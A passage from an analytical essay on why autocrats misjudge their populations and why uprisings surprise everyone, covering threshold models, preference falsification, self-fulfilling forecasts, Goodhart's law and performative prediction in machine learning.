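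| Alienating civilian allies | Argentina's Perón picks a fight with the Church, 1955 | 15% | 12–22% |
| Alienating the army or security services | Paraguay's Stroessner grooms a son whom the officers distrust | 26% | 19–30% |
| Handing power to a secret democrat or a weak defender | Franco chooses Juan Carlos as his successor in Spain | 8% | 7–12% |
| A major failure of foreign policy | Galtieri invades the Falklands, 1982 | 17% | 14–25% |

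The most common type concerns soldiers, and others concern bishops, business allies or foreign governments, so the 74% is not the share of rulers who misjudged a population. Greece's military junta, for example, sent tanks against protesting students in November 1973, and at least 34 people died. Treisman rated this only "maybe" a cause of the junta's fall, because its immediate effect was to bring a more hardline leader, Dimitrios Ioannidis, to power. He rated two later mistakes "very probably" causes. Ioannidis backed a coup in Cyprus that provoked a Turkish invasion, then ordered his commanders to attack Turkey on all fronts, but they refused. Ioannidis would have learned little about the Turks or his own generals from even a perfect survey of Greek opinion.

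### How far the count can be trusted

If one counts as mistakes only the cases that Treisman graded "very probably", the share falls to between 46% and 65%, which is still large. A research assistant classified 14 randomly chosen cases without seeing his results and, like him, attributed 12 of them to mistakes. Treisman reports 86% agreement on whether a mistake occurred, but this check is weaker than it looks because two people who each labelled 12 of the 14 cases "mistake" at random would agree about three-quarters of the time.

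The two also disagreed about which mistakes rulers had made. Treisman found a major failure of domestic policy in 14% of the sample, and his assistant in 50%. He takes such gaps as evidence that he was cautious, which may be right, but they also suggest that the shares in the table depend a good deal on who did the reading. The overall figure is more reliable, because about two-thirds of the rulers who made any mistake made at least two (three-quarters, according to the later essay), so Treisman could be wrong about many individual mistakes without changing it much.

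Hindsight is harder to deal with. The ten types of mistake include conceding too much and conceding too little, and repressing too hard and too softly, so once a regime has fallen, whatever the ruler did can look like the error. Abboud allowed free debate and fell within weeks, while Louis-Philippe refused to extend the vote from about 0.5% of the French population to 0.8% and had to flee to England. Treisman tried to guard against this by naming a feasible alternative for each mistake. He rejected about 7% of the candidates because the alternative would have required changing too much earlier history, but he still judged every case knowing how it had ended.

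The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only democratisations. Suppose that 1,000 autocracies each face a crisis, and 100 of them democratise, 74 after a mistake by the ruler. If rulers made similar mistakes in 90 of the 900 autocracies that survived, then 16% of all the rulers made mistakes, and a mistake raised the risk of democratisation from 3% to 45%. If they did so in 666 of the 900, then 74% of all the rulers made mistakes, and the risk was 10% with or without one. A study of only the 100 that democratised would find mistakes in 74% of them in either case.

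Treisman acknowledges this problem, makes no general causal claims, and writes that his project has "limited purchase" on why leaders make mistakes. He finds that mistakes contributed to democratisation in 59% of cases in the first wave (1828 to 1926) and in 79% since 1963. Opinion polls and modern communications evidently did not stop these later regimes from blundering. But only a study that included rulers who survived could show whether rulers in general blunder more than they used to.

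### Shocks instead of mistakes

The political scientist Michael Miller emphasises disruption in *Shock to the System* (2021). He reports that more than nine in ten transitions to democracy since 1800 either followed a major violent shock or happened when an established ruling party democratised through elections and won power again under democracy. A summary of the book from Miller's own university, George Washington University (2021), lists the domestic shocks as coups, civil wars and assassinations, and the foreign ones as defeat in war or the withdrawal of a stronger autocracy that had dominated the country. These shocks leave the regime insecure and give its opponents an opening. Miller told Democracy Digest that this violence among elites often has nothing to do with democracy when it begins.

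Treisman and Miller can often both be right about the same case. The Greek junta, for example, fell after the Turkish invasion, a shock that its own leader had provoked, and Treisman argues that coups often result from rulers' errors too. Miller's second route is a stronger challenge to the idea that rulers misread their people, because a party that holds free elections and later wins office again may have judged the voters quite well. Treisman would not call this a mistake either if the party democratised because it expected to do well under the new rules. But Miller's nine-in-ten figure also covers only transitions, so it leaves out the rulers who survived.

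### What well-informed dictators knew

A ruler who frightens his subjects makes it harder for himself to learn what they think. He cannot tell whether a crowd cheers out of love or fear, so he does not know how much to repress and how much to concede. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. Some autocracies have lasted for generations, which suggests that some autocrats can escape it.

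In *Dictatorship and Information*, Dimitrov (2023) argues that rulers can solve the dilemma by building institutions that collect information, and that communist regimes were unusually good at this. He worked mainly from internal documents in Bulgaria and China, because they reveal more than official publications, and also drew on 96 interviews.

Communist leaders heard about discontent from the party, from state security and from journalists who wrote classified bulletins. They used informers to find out what people would not say openly, but they also relied on what people told them voluntarily. Someone who writes to the authorities about a leaking roof or an empty shop runs little risk, because she is asking the state for help. Thousands of such letters can show where the shortages are. If fewer letters arrive, people may be content or may have stopped expecting an answer. Some regimes,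 including East Germany and Cuba, also set up institutes to study opinion.

According to Dimitrov, the institutions that appear first mostly help a regime punish dissent after the fact. More sophisticated ones come later and let leaders anticipate discontent and make concessions before it spreads. Other scholars have suggested that autocrats learn from semi-free elections or from protests they tolerate. Dimitrov thinks such elections and protests are mainly for show. Everyone, including the regime's opponents, can see the result of an election or the size of a march, whereas only the leaders read the internal reports.

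His own examples of how well this worked are mixed. East Germany's leaders had too little warning of the workers' unrest of 1953, which reached 14 of the country's 15 provinces. The rising in Lhasa in 1959 largely surprised Mao. In April 1999, 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement caught both of China's security ministries off guard when they gathered outside the leadership compound in Beijing.

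In 1983 the Stasi predicted that opposition groups would multiply, starting from the peace movement in the Protestant churches and spreading to the environment, human rights and alternative art and music. Dimitrov calls this forecast "exceedingly accurate". It covered only which groups would make up the organised opposition, so it is compatible with Popplewell's view that the Stasi largely failed to see the revolution coming. Because that opposition stayed tiny, most of the 70,000 people who marched through Leipzig in October 1989 cannot have belonged to it. Someone could therefore have predicted every group correctly without expecting the march.

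Even a ruler who understands both the public and the elite well enough to predict what is coming may not be able to control it. In the summer of 1989, Bulgaria's leader Todor Zhivkov knew that unrest was widespread and that members of his own Politburo were plotting to remove him. They removed him that November.

Dimitrov concludes that information helps dictatorships last longer under certain conditions but cannot preserve them indefinitely. The claim that it helps them last is plausible but hard to prove. Long-lived regimes have more time to build good information systems, so longevity may partly explain the quality of their information. Communist parties also controlled jobs, housing and the army, which would have helped them survive even if they had known less. Well-informed rulers also don't always give people what they want. Dimitrov told The China Project (*Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship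 and Information’*, 2023) that protests in China do not usually lead to compromise, and that the zero-COVID protests were an exception.

### How autocracies end

Autocracies differ greatly in how long they last. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes since the Second World War had lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships about 15, and single-party regimes about 23, excluding those that foreign armies kept in place. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, and China's is now 77 years old.

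When dictators fall, it is usually their own colleagues who remove them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik looked at 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds fell to coups, 11% to popular uprisings and 10% to public pressure for democracy. Assassins and foreign armies removed most of the rest. Among communist leaders, Dimitrov counts nineteen whose own politburos voted them out. *Regime Structures, Intra-Elite Factions and the Problem of Authoritarian Control*, a paper on East Germany after 1953, notes that popular opposition "only rarely causes regime collapse".

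This need not conflict with Treisman's finding that historians mention popular mobilisation in 75% to 84% of democratisations. Most dictators who fall are replaced by another dictator, and Svolik counted those cases too. He also classified each fall by the final blow, so a general who deposes a president because of mass protests counts as a coup. His data stop in 2008, before protests drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, so uprisings may now account for a larger share of falls.

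The rarity of successful uprisings does not show that rulers usually read their people correctly. Some rulers do learn from unrest. After the uprising of 1953, the Stasi concentrated its informers in the districts that had been restive, and East Germany had no comparable revolt for 36 years. But a ruler with a loyal army can be quite wrong about public opinion and suffer no consequences, because people who hate him may see no point in acting. So a long reign is evidence of control, but only weak evidence that the ruler could predict what his subjects would do.

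### What a fair count would need

To count fairly how often rulers misjudge, researchers would have to select decisions or years in power without knowing what happened next. The sample would include price rises that nobody protested against and rigged elections that passed quietly. For each case, researchers would need to establish what the ruler expected from documents written at the time, then compare this with what people did. They would record misjudgements of the public separately from misjudgements of generals or foreign powers, and errors of information separately from errors of calculation. Ideally, the people who judged whether a decision was a mistake would not know how it turned out.

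They would also have to compare rulers' judgements with the base rate. Serious uprisings are rare, so a secret police chief who predicts every year that there will be none will nearly always be right. A chief would deserve credit only if his reports warned of more danger before years with uprisings than before other years.

Researchers could begin such a count by scoring the decades of reports left by the Stasi and its Bulgarian counterpart. But these archives are open because the regimes that kept them collapsed. Governments still in power rarely let anyone check their forecasts. When Dimitrov looked up the number of spies in Changchun in a Chinese police almanac from 2003, he found that someone had deleted the figures.

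## Why uprisings surprise even those who take part

Revolutionaries often fail to see their own revolution coming. At the start of 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like him would not live to see Russia's great upheaval, and the Tsar fell within weeks. In December 1978, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. The economist Timur Kuran collected these examples in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to show that revolutions surprise revolutionaries as well as rulers. His article *Now out of Never* (1991) reports a 1990 survey in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

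These East Germans knew what they thought of their government, and no frightened official had filtered the facts for them. But they did not know how many others would march, and many people would march only if enough others did.

### One person in a crowd of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of such decisions. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she joins in. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Bold or angry people have low thresholds, and people with a lot to lose have high ones.

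Suppose a hundred people are standing in a square. One of them will riot even if nobody else does, so his threshold is 0. Another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to a threshold of 99. When the first man breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins him, and then the person with a threshold of 2 joins them both. The riot grows by one person at a time until all hundred have joined.

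If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first man still breaks his window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from a hundred to one. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

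For any crowd, let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and $r_t$ the share who are rioting at time $t$. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the riot stops growing when it first reaches a level at which $F(r) = r$. The outcome depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, and the average can be badly misleading. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the example of a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1. These people are far keener to riot than Granovetter's hundred, but none of them will go first, so nothing happens.

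In a country of millions, thousands of people would share each threshold, so replacing one of them would change nothing. But a large population can still be close to a tipping point. Granovetter took thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters gradually increases to six in a hundred. Just beyond that value, the number jumps to nearly a hundred. No single person causes this jump, so it would happen in a crowd of any size.

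Large populations also gather in many smaller crowds. Granovetter imagined a city with evenly spread thresholds, where each crowd is made up of a hundred inhabitants chosen at random. By his calculation, just over half the crowds would produce no rioters or only one, because the people needed to start a riot happened to be elsewhere. Two cities with the same mix of people could therefore have very different histories.

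Macy and Evtushenko found that the model exaggerates this fragility because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. They gave simulated people a small chance of joining too early or holding back too long, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared. One missing threshold no longer stops a riot if somebody else may join by accident. Small random errors could also start a riot in a crowd that had too few people willing to go first, and outcomes then followed the general strength of feeling more closely. Both effects were stronger in larger groups. If real people are as erratic as this, measuring public discontent is more useful than Granovetter's example suggests, although an uprising can still surprise everyone when a population is near a tipping point.

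### The price of speaking out

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Kuran explained them by preference falsification, in which a person's public preference, the one she expresses in front of others, differs from her private preference, the position she would take in a secret ballot. Preference falsification may also have misled pollsters in Chile.

In his model, she considers how others will reward or punish her, and how much it bothers her to misrepresent herself. She ignores the effect of her choice on the country, because one person's effect is tiny. Let $x$ be her private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let $S$ be the share of people she expects to side publicly with the opposition. She joins the opposition when

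$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1-S) + N(1-x).$$

Here $F$ is what the opposition's supporters can offer her, $f$ is what the government's supporters can offer, and $N$ is the value she places on being honest. ($F$ no longer means the share of people below a threshold.) In the simplest case, where each function equals the number inside its brackets, she joins when $S$ exceeds $1-x$. If her private preference is 0.8, she needs to see 20% of the population in opposition. If the government doubles the rewards for loyalty, she needs to see about 47%, even though her opinion has not changed.

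*Now out of Never* describes a hypothetical society of ten people. Each person joins the public opposition once it reaches a certain share of the population, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. At first, only the first person opposes the government openly, and opposition stays at 10% because everyone else's threshold is higher. Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a ministry, which lowers her threshold from 20 to 10%. She throws an egg at the leader during an official rally, and opposition rises to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, which brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in opposition.

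Kuran then describes a society that is identical except that the third person's threshold is 30 instead of 20. The second person again has a bad day and throws an egg, but the opposition stops at 20%.

| Society | Thresholds (%) | Average threshold | Public opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the incident | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10% |
| First, after it | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 90% |
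| Second, before the incident | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 48 | 10% |
| Second, after it | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 20% |

The woman with the egg cannot tell which society she lives in, and neither can the secret police if they can see only that one person in ten complains.

Even a good poll of discontent would not show when a revolt will happen. Discontent can rise for years without any visible effect if the people who would have to act first are still too frightened. Kuran cites work by the sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. In his model, discontent cannot start a revolution by itself, but it still matters because a small incident does not threaten a regime that people privately like.

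### Marches as signals

In these models a bigger crowd attracts people because it is safer or offers company. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann added another reason in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), a study of the Monday marches in Leipzig. People who stay at home learn something from a march about the regime and what others think of it.

Each East German knew how the state had treated her and perhaps her friends, but not how many others had been treated similarly. Marching was risky, so people who marched gave credible evidence that they were unhappy. Everyone expected committed dissidents to march whatever happened, so their presence revealed little. But when ordinary people with jobs and children joined in, onlookers learned that the discontent went well beyond the dissidents.

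In Lohmann's account, people compare the size of a crowd with the size they had expected. Ten thousand marchers can weaken a regime if everyone expected one thousand, but can help it if everyone expected fifty thousand. The Leipzig marches grew from one Monday to the next, and people across the country learned something new from each one. Her account fits this timing better than a fixed list of thresholds does, and it also helps to explain why the Stasi's files were a poor guide.

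### What a perfectly informed observer could do

Someone who knew all ten thresholds in Kuran's first society could see that it was one small change away from revolution. She still could not predict the date, because the thresholds don't show when someone will have a bad day at a ministry. But she could tell the ruler which person to keep happy, which might be very useful for preventing a revolt.

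No real observer has such a list, but she could learn part of it. Researchers can measure hidden opinion with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without revealing who holds it. They split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, but not which. The other group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.5 means that about half of the respondents support the president.

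Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated that about 80% of Russians supported Putin, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly (*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2017). Fear evidently did not account for most of his approval rating at the time. The result also shows that researchers should measure preference falsification in each country rather than assume it wherever the ruler is a dictator.

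Still, a list experiment cannot find thresholds. With a thousand people in each group, its margin of error is typically about plus or minus eight points, whereas the average thresholds of Kuran's two societies differ by one point. The experiment also measures only how many people hold an opinion. Two people who dislike the government equally may have thresholds of 10% and 80%, because one is single and the other has a child at a state university. And publishing a finding that most people secretly opposed the regime might start a revolution, since Kuran lists this kind of exposure among the possible triggers.

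The sociologist Charles Kurzman doubts that thresholds are settled before the event. In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), he draws on interviews and other accounts by Iranians who lived through 1978. They describe confusion, rumours and constant attention to what everyone else was doing. People who had never considered protesting decided to join once they believed the movement might succeed, and some changed their minds from one week to the next. Kurzman calls his account an "anti-explanation" because he thinks no list of prior conditions would have let anyone predict the outcome.

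If Kurzman is right, a 1977 survey asking Iranians how many others would have to march before they did would have collected guesses. A better questionnaire would not have helped, because the respondents would not have known the answer either. Nobody working with information from 1977 could have reduced the error, though an observer who followed the crowds from day to day could have kept improving her estimate. One weakness of Kurzman's evidence is that people who describe a revolution afterwards may remember more confusion than they felt, or may not want to admit that they had long supported or hated the old regime.

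Even if private opinions did not change, knowing them all might not be enough to tell whether a revolution was possible. *Regime change and revolutionary entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a society in which the same conditions allow two stable outcomes. In one, a revolution may happen, and in the other it certainly will not, because people do not expect one another to take part. To tell which outcome applied, an observer would also have to know what people believed about each other. In the model, a small revolutionary vanguard uses violence to change those beliefs, by making people think that hostility to the government is widespread.

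### Collins's forecast of Soviet decline

In May 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a symposium on prediction. Kuran argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutions would keep surprising the world because people conceal what they want. The sociologist Randall Collins replied that prediction is possible with the right theory and accurate data, and he offered his own forecast of the Soviet collapse as proof.

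Collins reasoned from geography and military burdens that the Soviet Union would collapse in the next 30 to 50 years. According to *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel, 2017), he argued that the country had lost the advantage of a position on the edge of the state system and that its borders had become too long to defend. He presented this forecast to American audiences in 1980, when many of them thought that their own side was losing the Cold War. When a colleague questioned the forecast on a mailing list, the sociologist Stephen Sanderson (1995) confirmed that Collins had written his essay around 1980 and published it in a book in 1986.

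The forecast was bold and right about the collapse, but its timing was less impressive. Counted from 1980, the period runs from 2010 to 2030, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Tsirel counts the prediction as correct, which is fair if Collins meant fifty years as an outer limit, but a forecast that allows half a century has a good chance of being right. Other people had also predicted the end of the Soviet Union. In 1970, for example, the dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether it would last until 1984, and he expected a war with China to destroy it. Since several people made such forecasts for different reasons, one success is weak evidence that the theory behind it was right.

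Sanderson took the argument seriously but thought Collins might simply have been lucky. A Russian critique, *Macrohistory: criticism of the sociology in the long run*, objects that the Soviet economy had stagnated and the army decayed before foreign policy visibly failed. If so, the overstretched empire may have been as much a symptom of decline as its cause.

Collins's wider point still holds despite these objections. His book *Macrohistory* (1999) describes how scholars of revolution shifted their attention from popular discontent to breakdown at the top, which begins when a state runs short of money. Outsiders can observe debts and military spending much more easily than thresholds, so they may be able to tell that a state is in long-term trouble without knowing when people will take to the streets. This is compatible with Kuran's claim. A Soviet general who had read Collins in the summer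 of 1989 would have had good reason to worry about the coming decades, but no warning of what would happen in October. François Chazel, a French sociologist who weighed the arguments, also gave some credit to the case for unpredictability, because so much remains uncertain about whether people will mobilise.

### Whether the theory explains too much

If a regime falls, a follower of Kuran can say that the thresholds must have lined up, and if it survives, that there must have been a gap in them. Nobody measured the thresholds beforehand, so neither outcome could have counted against the theory. The theory has also spread very easily. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces talk of a "Twitter Revolution" in the Arab world back to Granovetter, Kuran and Lohmann, and argues that important things were lost as the ideas spread.

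This objection is right about individual cases. A threshold model shows how a small incident could bring down a regime that looks stable, so great events need not have great causes. But the model does not show that this happened in Tehran or Leipzig. Evidence gathered afterwards is also unreliable, because preference falsification changes direction once the opposition has won, and former loyalists then have good reason to claim that they always opposed the old regime.

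Kuran did make one prediction, that surprises would continue. He repeated the argument after the Arab uprisings of 2011 in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*. Events since then have hardly contradicted him, but such a prediction is very easy to fulfil. Nepal's 2025 uprising counts slightly against his explanation, because it was still a shock even though people there could criticise the government openly.

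Parts of the theory are easier to test. If fear hides opposition, people should reveal more of it in secret than in public, which researchers can check with list experiments. If people join because others do, they should become more willing to march when they learn that many others will. In 2016, economists tested this with students in Hong Kong before the yearly protest march on 1 July. They told a randomly chosen group how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that they had underestimated this number became *less* likely to march, perhaps because they felt less needed.

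That was one march in one city, and a fairly safe one compared with Leipzig in 1989, where safety in numbers mattered much more. But the result contradicts the assumption shared by all threshold models, at least for that march. A bigger crowd can persuade some people to join and others to stay at home, so a forecaster would have to know which kind of people she was dealing with to predict whether news of a high turnout would make them more or less likely to join.

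## Forecasts that change what they forecast

When economists told students in Hong Kong how many others planned to march, the information changed how many of the students marched. The figure was a forecast of turnout and also became one of its causes. Philosophers call a prediction reflexive if it changes the outcome it predicts once people learn of it or act on it. More data on the students would not have removed the effect, because they were reacting to the figure they had been given.

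### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a flourishing American bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and worried depositors queue to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so by the end of the next day it really is insolvent. The rumour was false when it started and came true because people believed it. Merton pointed out that astronomers have no such problem, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", one that people make false by reacting to it. A warning of heavy traffic, for example, may send so many drivers another way that the road stays clear. (Karl Popper named such influence the "Oedipus effect".)

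Merton was mainly interested in racial prejudice. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they expected them to break strikes. The excluded workers had few other ways to find a job, so many did break strikes, and the unionists felt vindicated. But Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions admitted Black workers, and Merton took this as evidence that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking. A correct prediction may therefore show only that the person who made it had the power to bring it about.

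False beliefs can become true because people act on them, but the effect is often modest, and it is weaker where some people can check the facts. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for Merton's parable of a sound bank ruined by a run. Runs on sound American banks did happen, and they could force a bank to suspend withdrawals for a while. But the banks that failed in the Chicago panic of 1932 had been in worse condition beforehand than those that survived. Solvent banks kept the confidence of their large depositors, who knew more about their finances. Biggs also describes experiments in which researchers chose pupils at random and told teachers that these pupils had great potential. Under the most favourable conditions, 63% of them later scored above the median of the other pupils, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

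### When a published forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people could react to a published forecast in ways that made it false. Two 1954 papers proved that some forecast would still come true if the public's reaction was continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, proved this for market prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon proved it for election polls.

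Suppose that a candidate's supporters become complacent when she is ahead, so that her share of the vote is 0.8 minus half the published forecast. If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets 50%. If he publishes 40%, she gets 60%. To find a forecast $P$ that comes true, he has to solve

$$P = 0.8 - 0.5P,$$

which gives $P = 0.8/1.5$, or about 53.3%. If he publishes that number, the voters react to it, and she gets 53.3%.

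The general proof is easy to picture for a single vote share. Draw a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. A forecast is correct wherever the reaction curve meets the diagonal, on which the two are equal. At a forecast of 0 the result cannot be below 0, so the curve begins on or above the diagonal. At a forecast of 100% the result cannot be above 100%, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve without breaks has to meet the diagonal somewhere in between. (With several quantities at once, the proof needs a result from topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

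If the curve of results against forecasts has a break, it may never cross the diagonal, where the result equals the forecast. Suppose a candidate gets 55% of the vote if the forecast is below 50%, but only 45% if it is 50% or more, perhaps because her opponents then form an alliance. Any forecast below 50% is too low and any other is too high, so no single published number can be correct, even if the pollster knows exactly how everyone will react.

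Even where a correct forecast exists, it may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know exactly how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe him. Researchers who study elections don't even agree on the direction of that reaction. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes a continuing dispute over whether the early leader tends to gain further support or lose it to the underdog, and the answer may vary from country to country. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when a forecast has to be right on average in an uncertain economy, a correct one may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

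Sometimes more than one forecast could also come true. In Kuran's first society of ten people, before anyone throws an egg, one person opposes the government openly. A forecast that opposition will stay at 10% would be correct. But if everybody believed a forecast of 90%, the nine people with thresholds of 80% or lower would all oppose the government openly, making that forecast correct too. People's opinions of the government are the same in both cases. Palacio-Vera draws a similar conclusion about groups made up almost entirely of "trackers", his word for people who do what they expect others to do. If trackers fully believe a forecaster, a public prediction can be right even when no correct private prediction was possible. The forecaster has chosen the outcome by announcing it, which is closer to control than to foresight.

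### Relations that fail when a government relies on them

A government can change people's behaviour without publishing any forecast, by adopting a new policy based on old data. People decide what to do partly by considering what the government is likely to do, so a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic models in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

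His best-known example is the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published nearly a century of British data in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Many economists of the 1960s concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by tolerating higher inflation. In the United States, unemployment was down to 3.5% in 1969, with inflation at about 5.5%. By 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%, a combination inconsistent with the old curve. Workers and firms had come to expect inflation and built it into wages and prices, so it no longer encouraged firms to hire. The rise in oil prices after 1973 also explains part of the change. But Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the relation would break down if governments tried to exploit it. They could predict this because they had a theory of why people had behaved as they did, which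 the curve did not provide.

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, as the claim that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target.

A good example comes from his own employer. For much of the period from 1973 to 1980, the Bank penalised commercial banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly, because it regarded deposit growth as a guide to later inflation. The banks got round the rule by guaranteeing short-term IOUs that firms sold to investors, so the firms still got their money but none of it counted as a bank deposit. When the Bank ended the scheme in June 1980, this business returned to the banks, and the official measure of money grew much faster than the government's new target of 7% to 11% a year. A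 forecast based on the old link between money and prices would have shown inflation rising, but it fell from 18% in 1980 to below 5% in 1983.

The Phillips curve failed because people's expectations changed. The British money figures failed because banks had a reason to alter them, and dictators who judge their officials by numbers face the same problem. Bulgaria's leaders learned from letters of complaint where the shortages were, but if the party had punished districts that produced many letters, local officials would have found ways to stop people writing.

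### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized these problems in machine learning. In one example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges a high interest rate to those who look risky. The high rate makes them more likely to default, even though the bank never tells them what it predicted.

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed population. Here the population depends on the model. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when someone uses the model, and $\ell$ for the loss, such as the squared error on one case $Z$. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the population that it helps to create:

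$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it has itself produced:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

There is no reason to retrain a stable model, because new data would lead back to the same model. But the test for stability compares the model with its rivals only on data collected while that model is in use. Finding the optimal model also requires asking what would have happened if people had been living with a different one.

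Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a school. Suppose the school has equal numbers of strong and weak pupils. If a model gives everyone a 50% chance of passing an exam, 70% of the strong pupils and 30% of the weak ones pass. But teachers give more attention to pupils with better forecasts, so each ten-point rise or fall in a pupil's forecast moves that pupil's real chance two points in the same direction.

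| Model | Strong pupils: forecast | Strong pupils: pass rate | Weak pupils: forecast | Weak pupils: pass rate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original pass rates | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model exaggerates, but it scores better because its exaggeration pushes the two groups further apart, which makes the results easier to predict. It is "optimal" only in that it minimises error. The weak pupils do worst under it, so a school that cared about them would have to choose a different loss function.

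Companies usually deal with a changing population by retraining their models on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved when this process settles down. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

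$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of its previous value. If any of the conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases.

For the pollster, who wants to minimise squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ only has to be below 1. Each extra point in his forecast lowers the candidate's result by half a point, which makes $\varepsilon$ 0.5. If he starts at 60% and publishes each result as his next forecast, he gets 50%, 55%, 52.5% and 53.75%, and approaches 53.3% without knowing the formula. If each extra point lowers her result by 1.5 points instead, and 53.3% is still the correct forecast, then starting at 50% gives results of 58.3%, 45.8% and 64.6%, each further from the answer. And if her result drops abruptly from 55% to 45% as his forecast rises, he will alternate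 between those two numbers forever. His best single forecast is then 50%, which will be wrong by five points.

All this requires a model to have the same effect every time someone uses it. That may be roughly true of borrowers over a few months. It is much less plausible for an electorate that remembers how wrong the last poll was, or for a country on the edge of a revolution, where the forecaster does not get several attempts.

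### What research found in 2025 and 2026

Reactions often jump at a threshold. School counsellors, for example, may give extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a fixed cutoff. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) showed that a forecaster can handle such jumps by choosing at random between forecasts. The pollster whose voters jump at 50% could toss a coin and publish 50% for heads and slightly less for tails. The candidate would get 45% after heads and 55% after tails, so over many elections the average forecast and the average result would both be about 50%. Perdomo also proved that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently by observing how people respond, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

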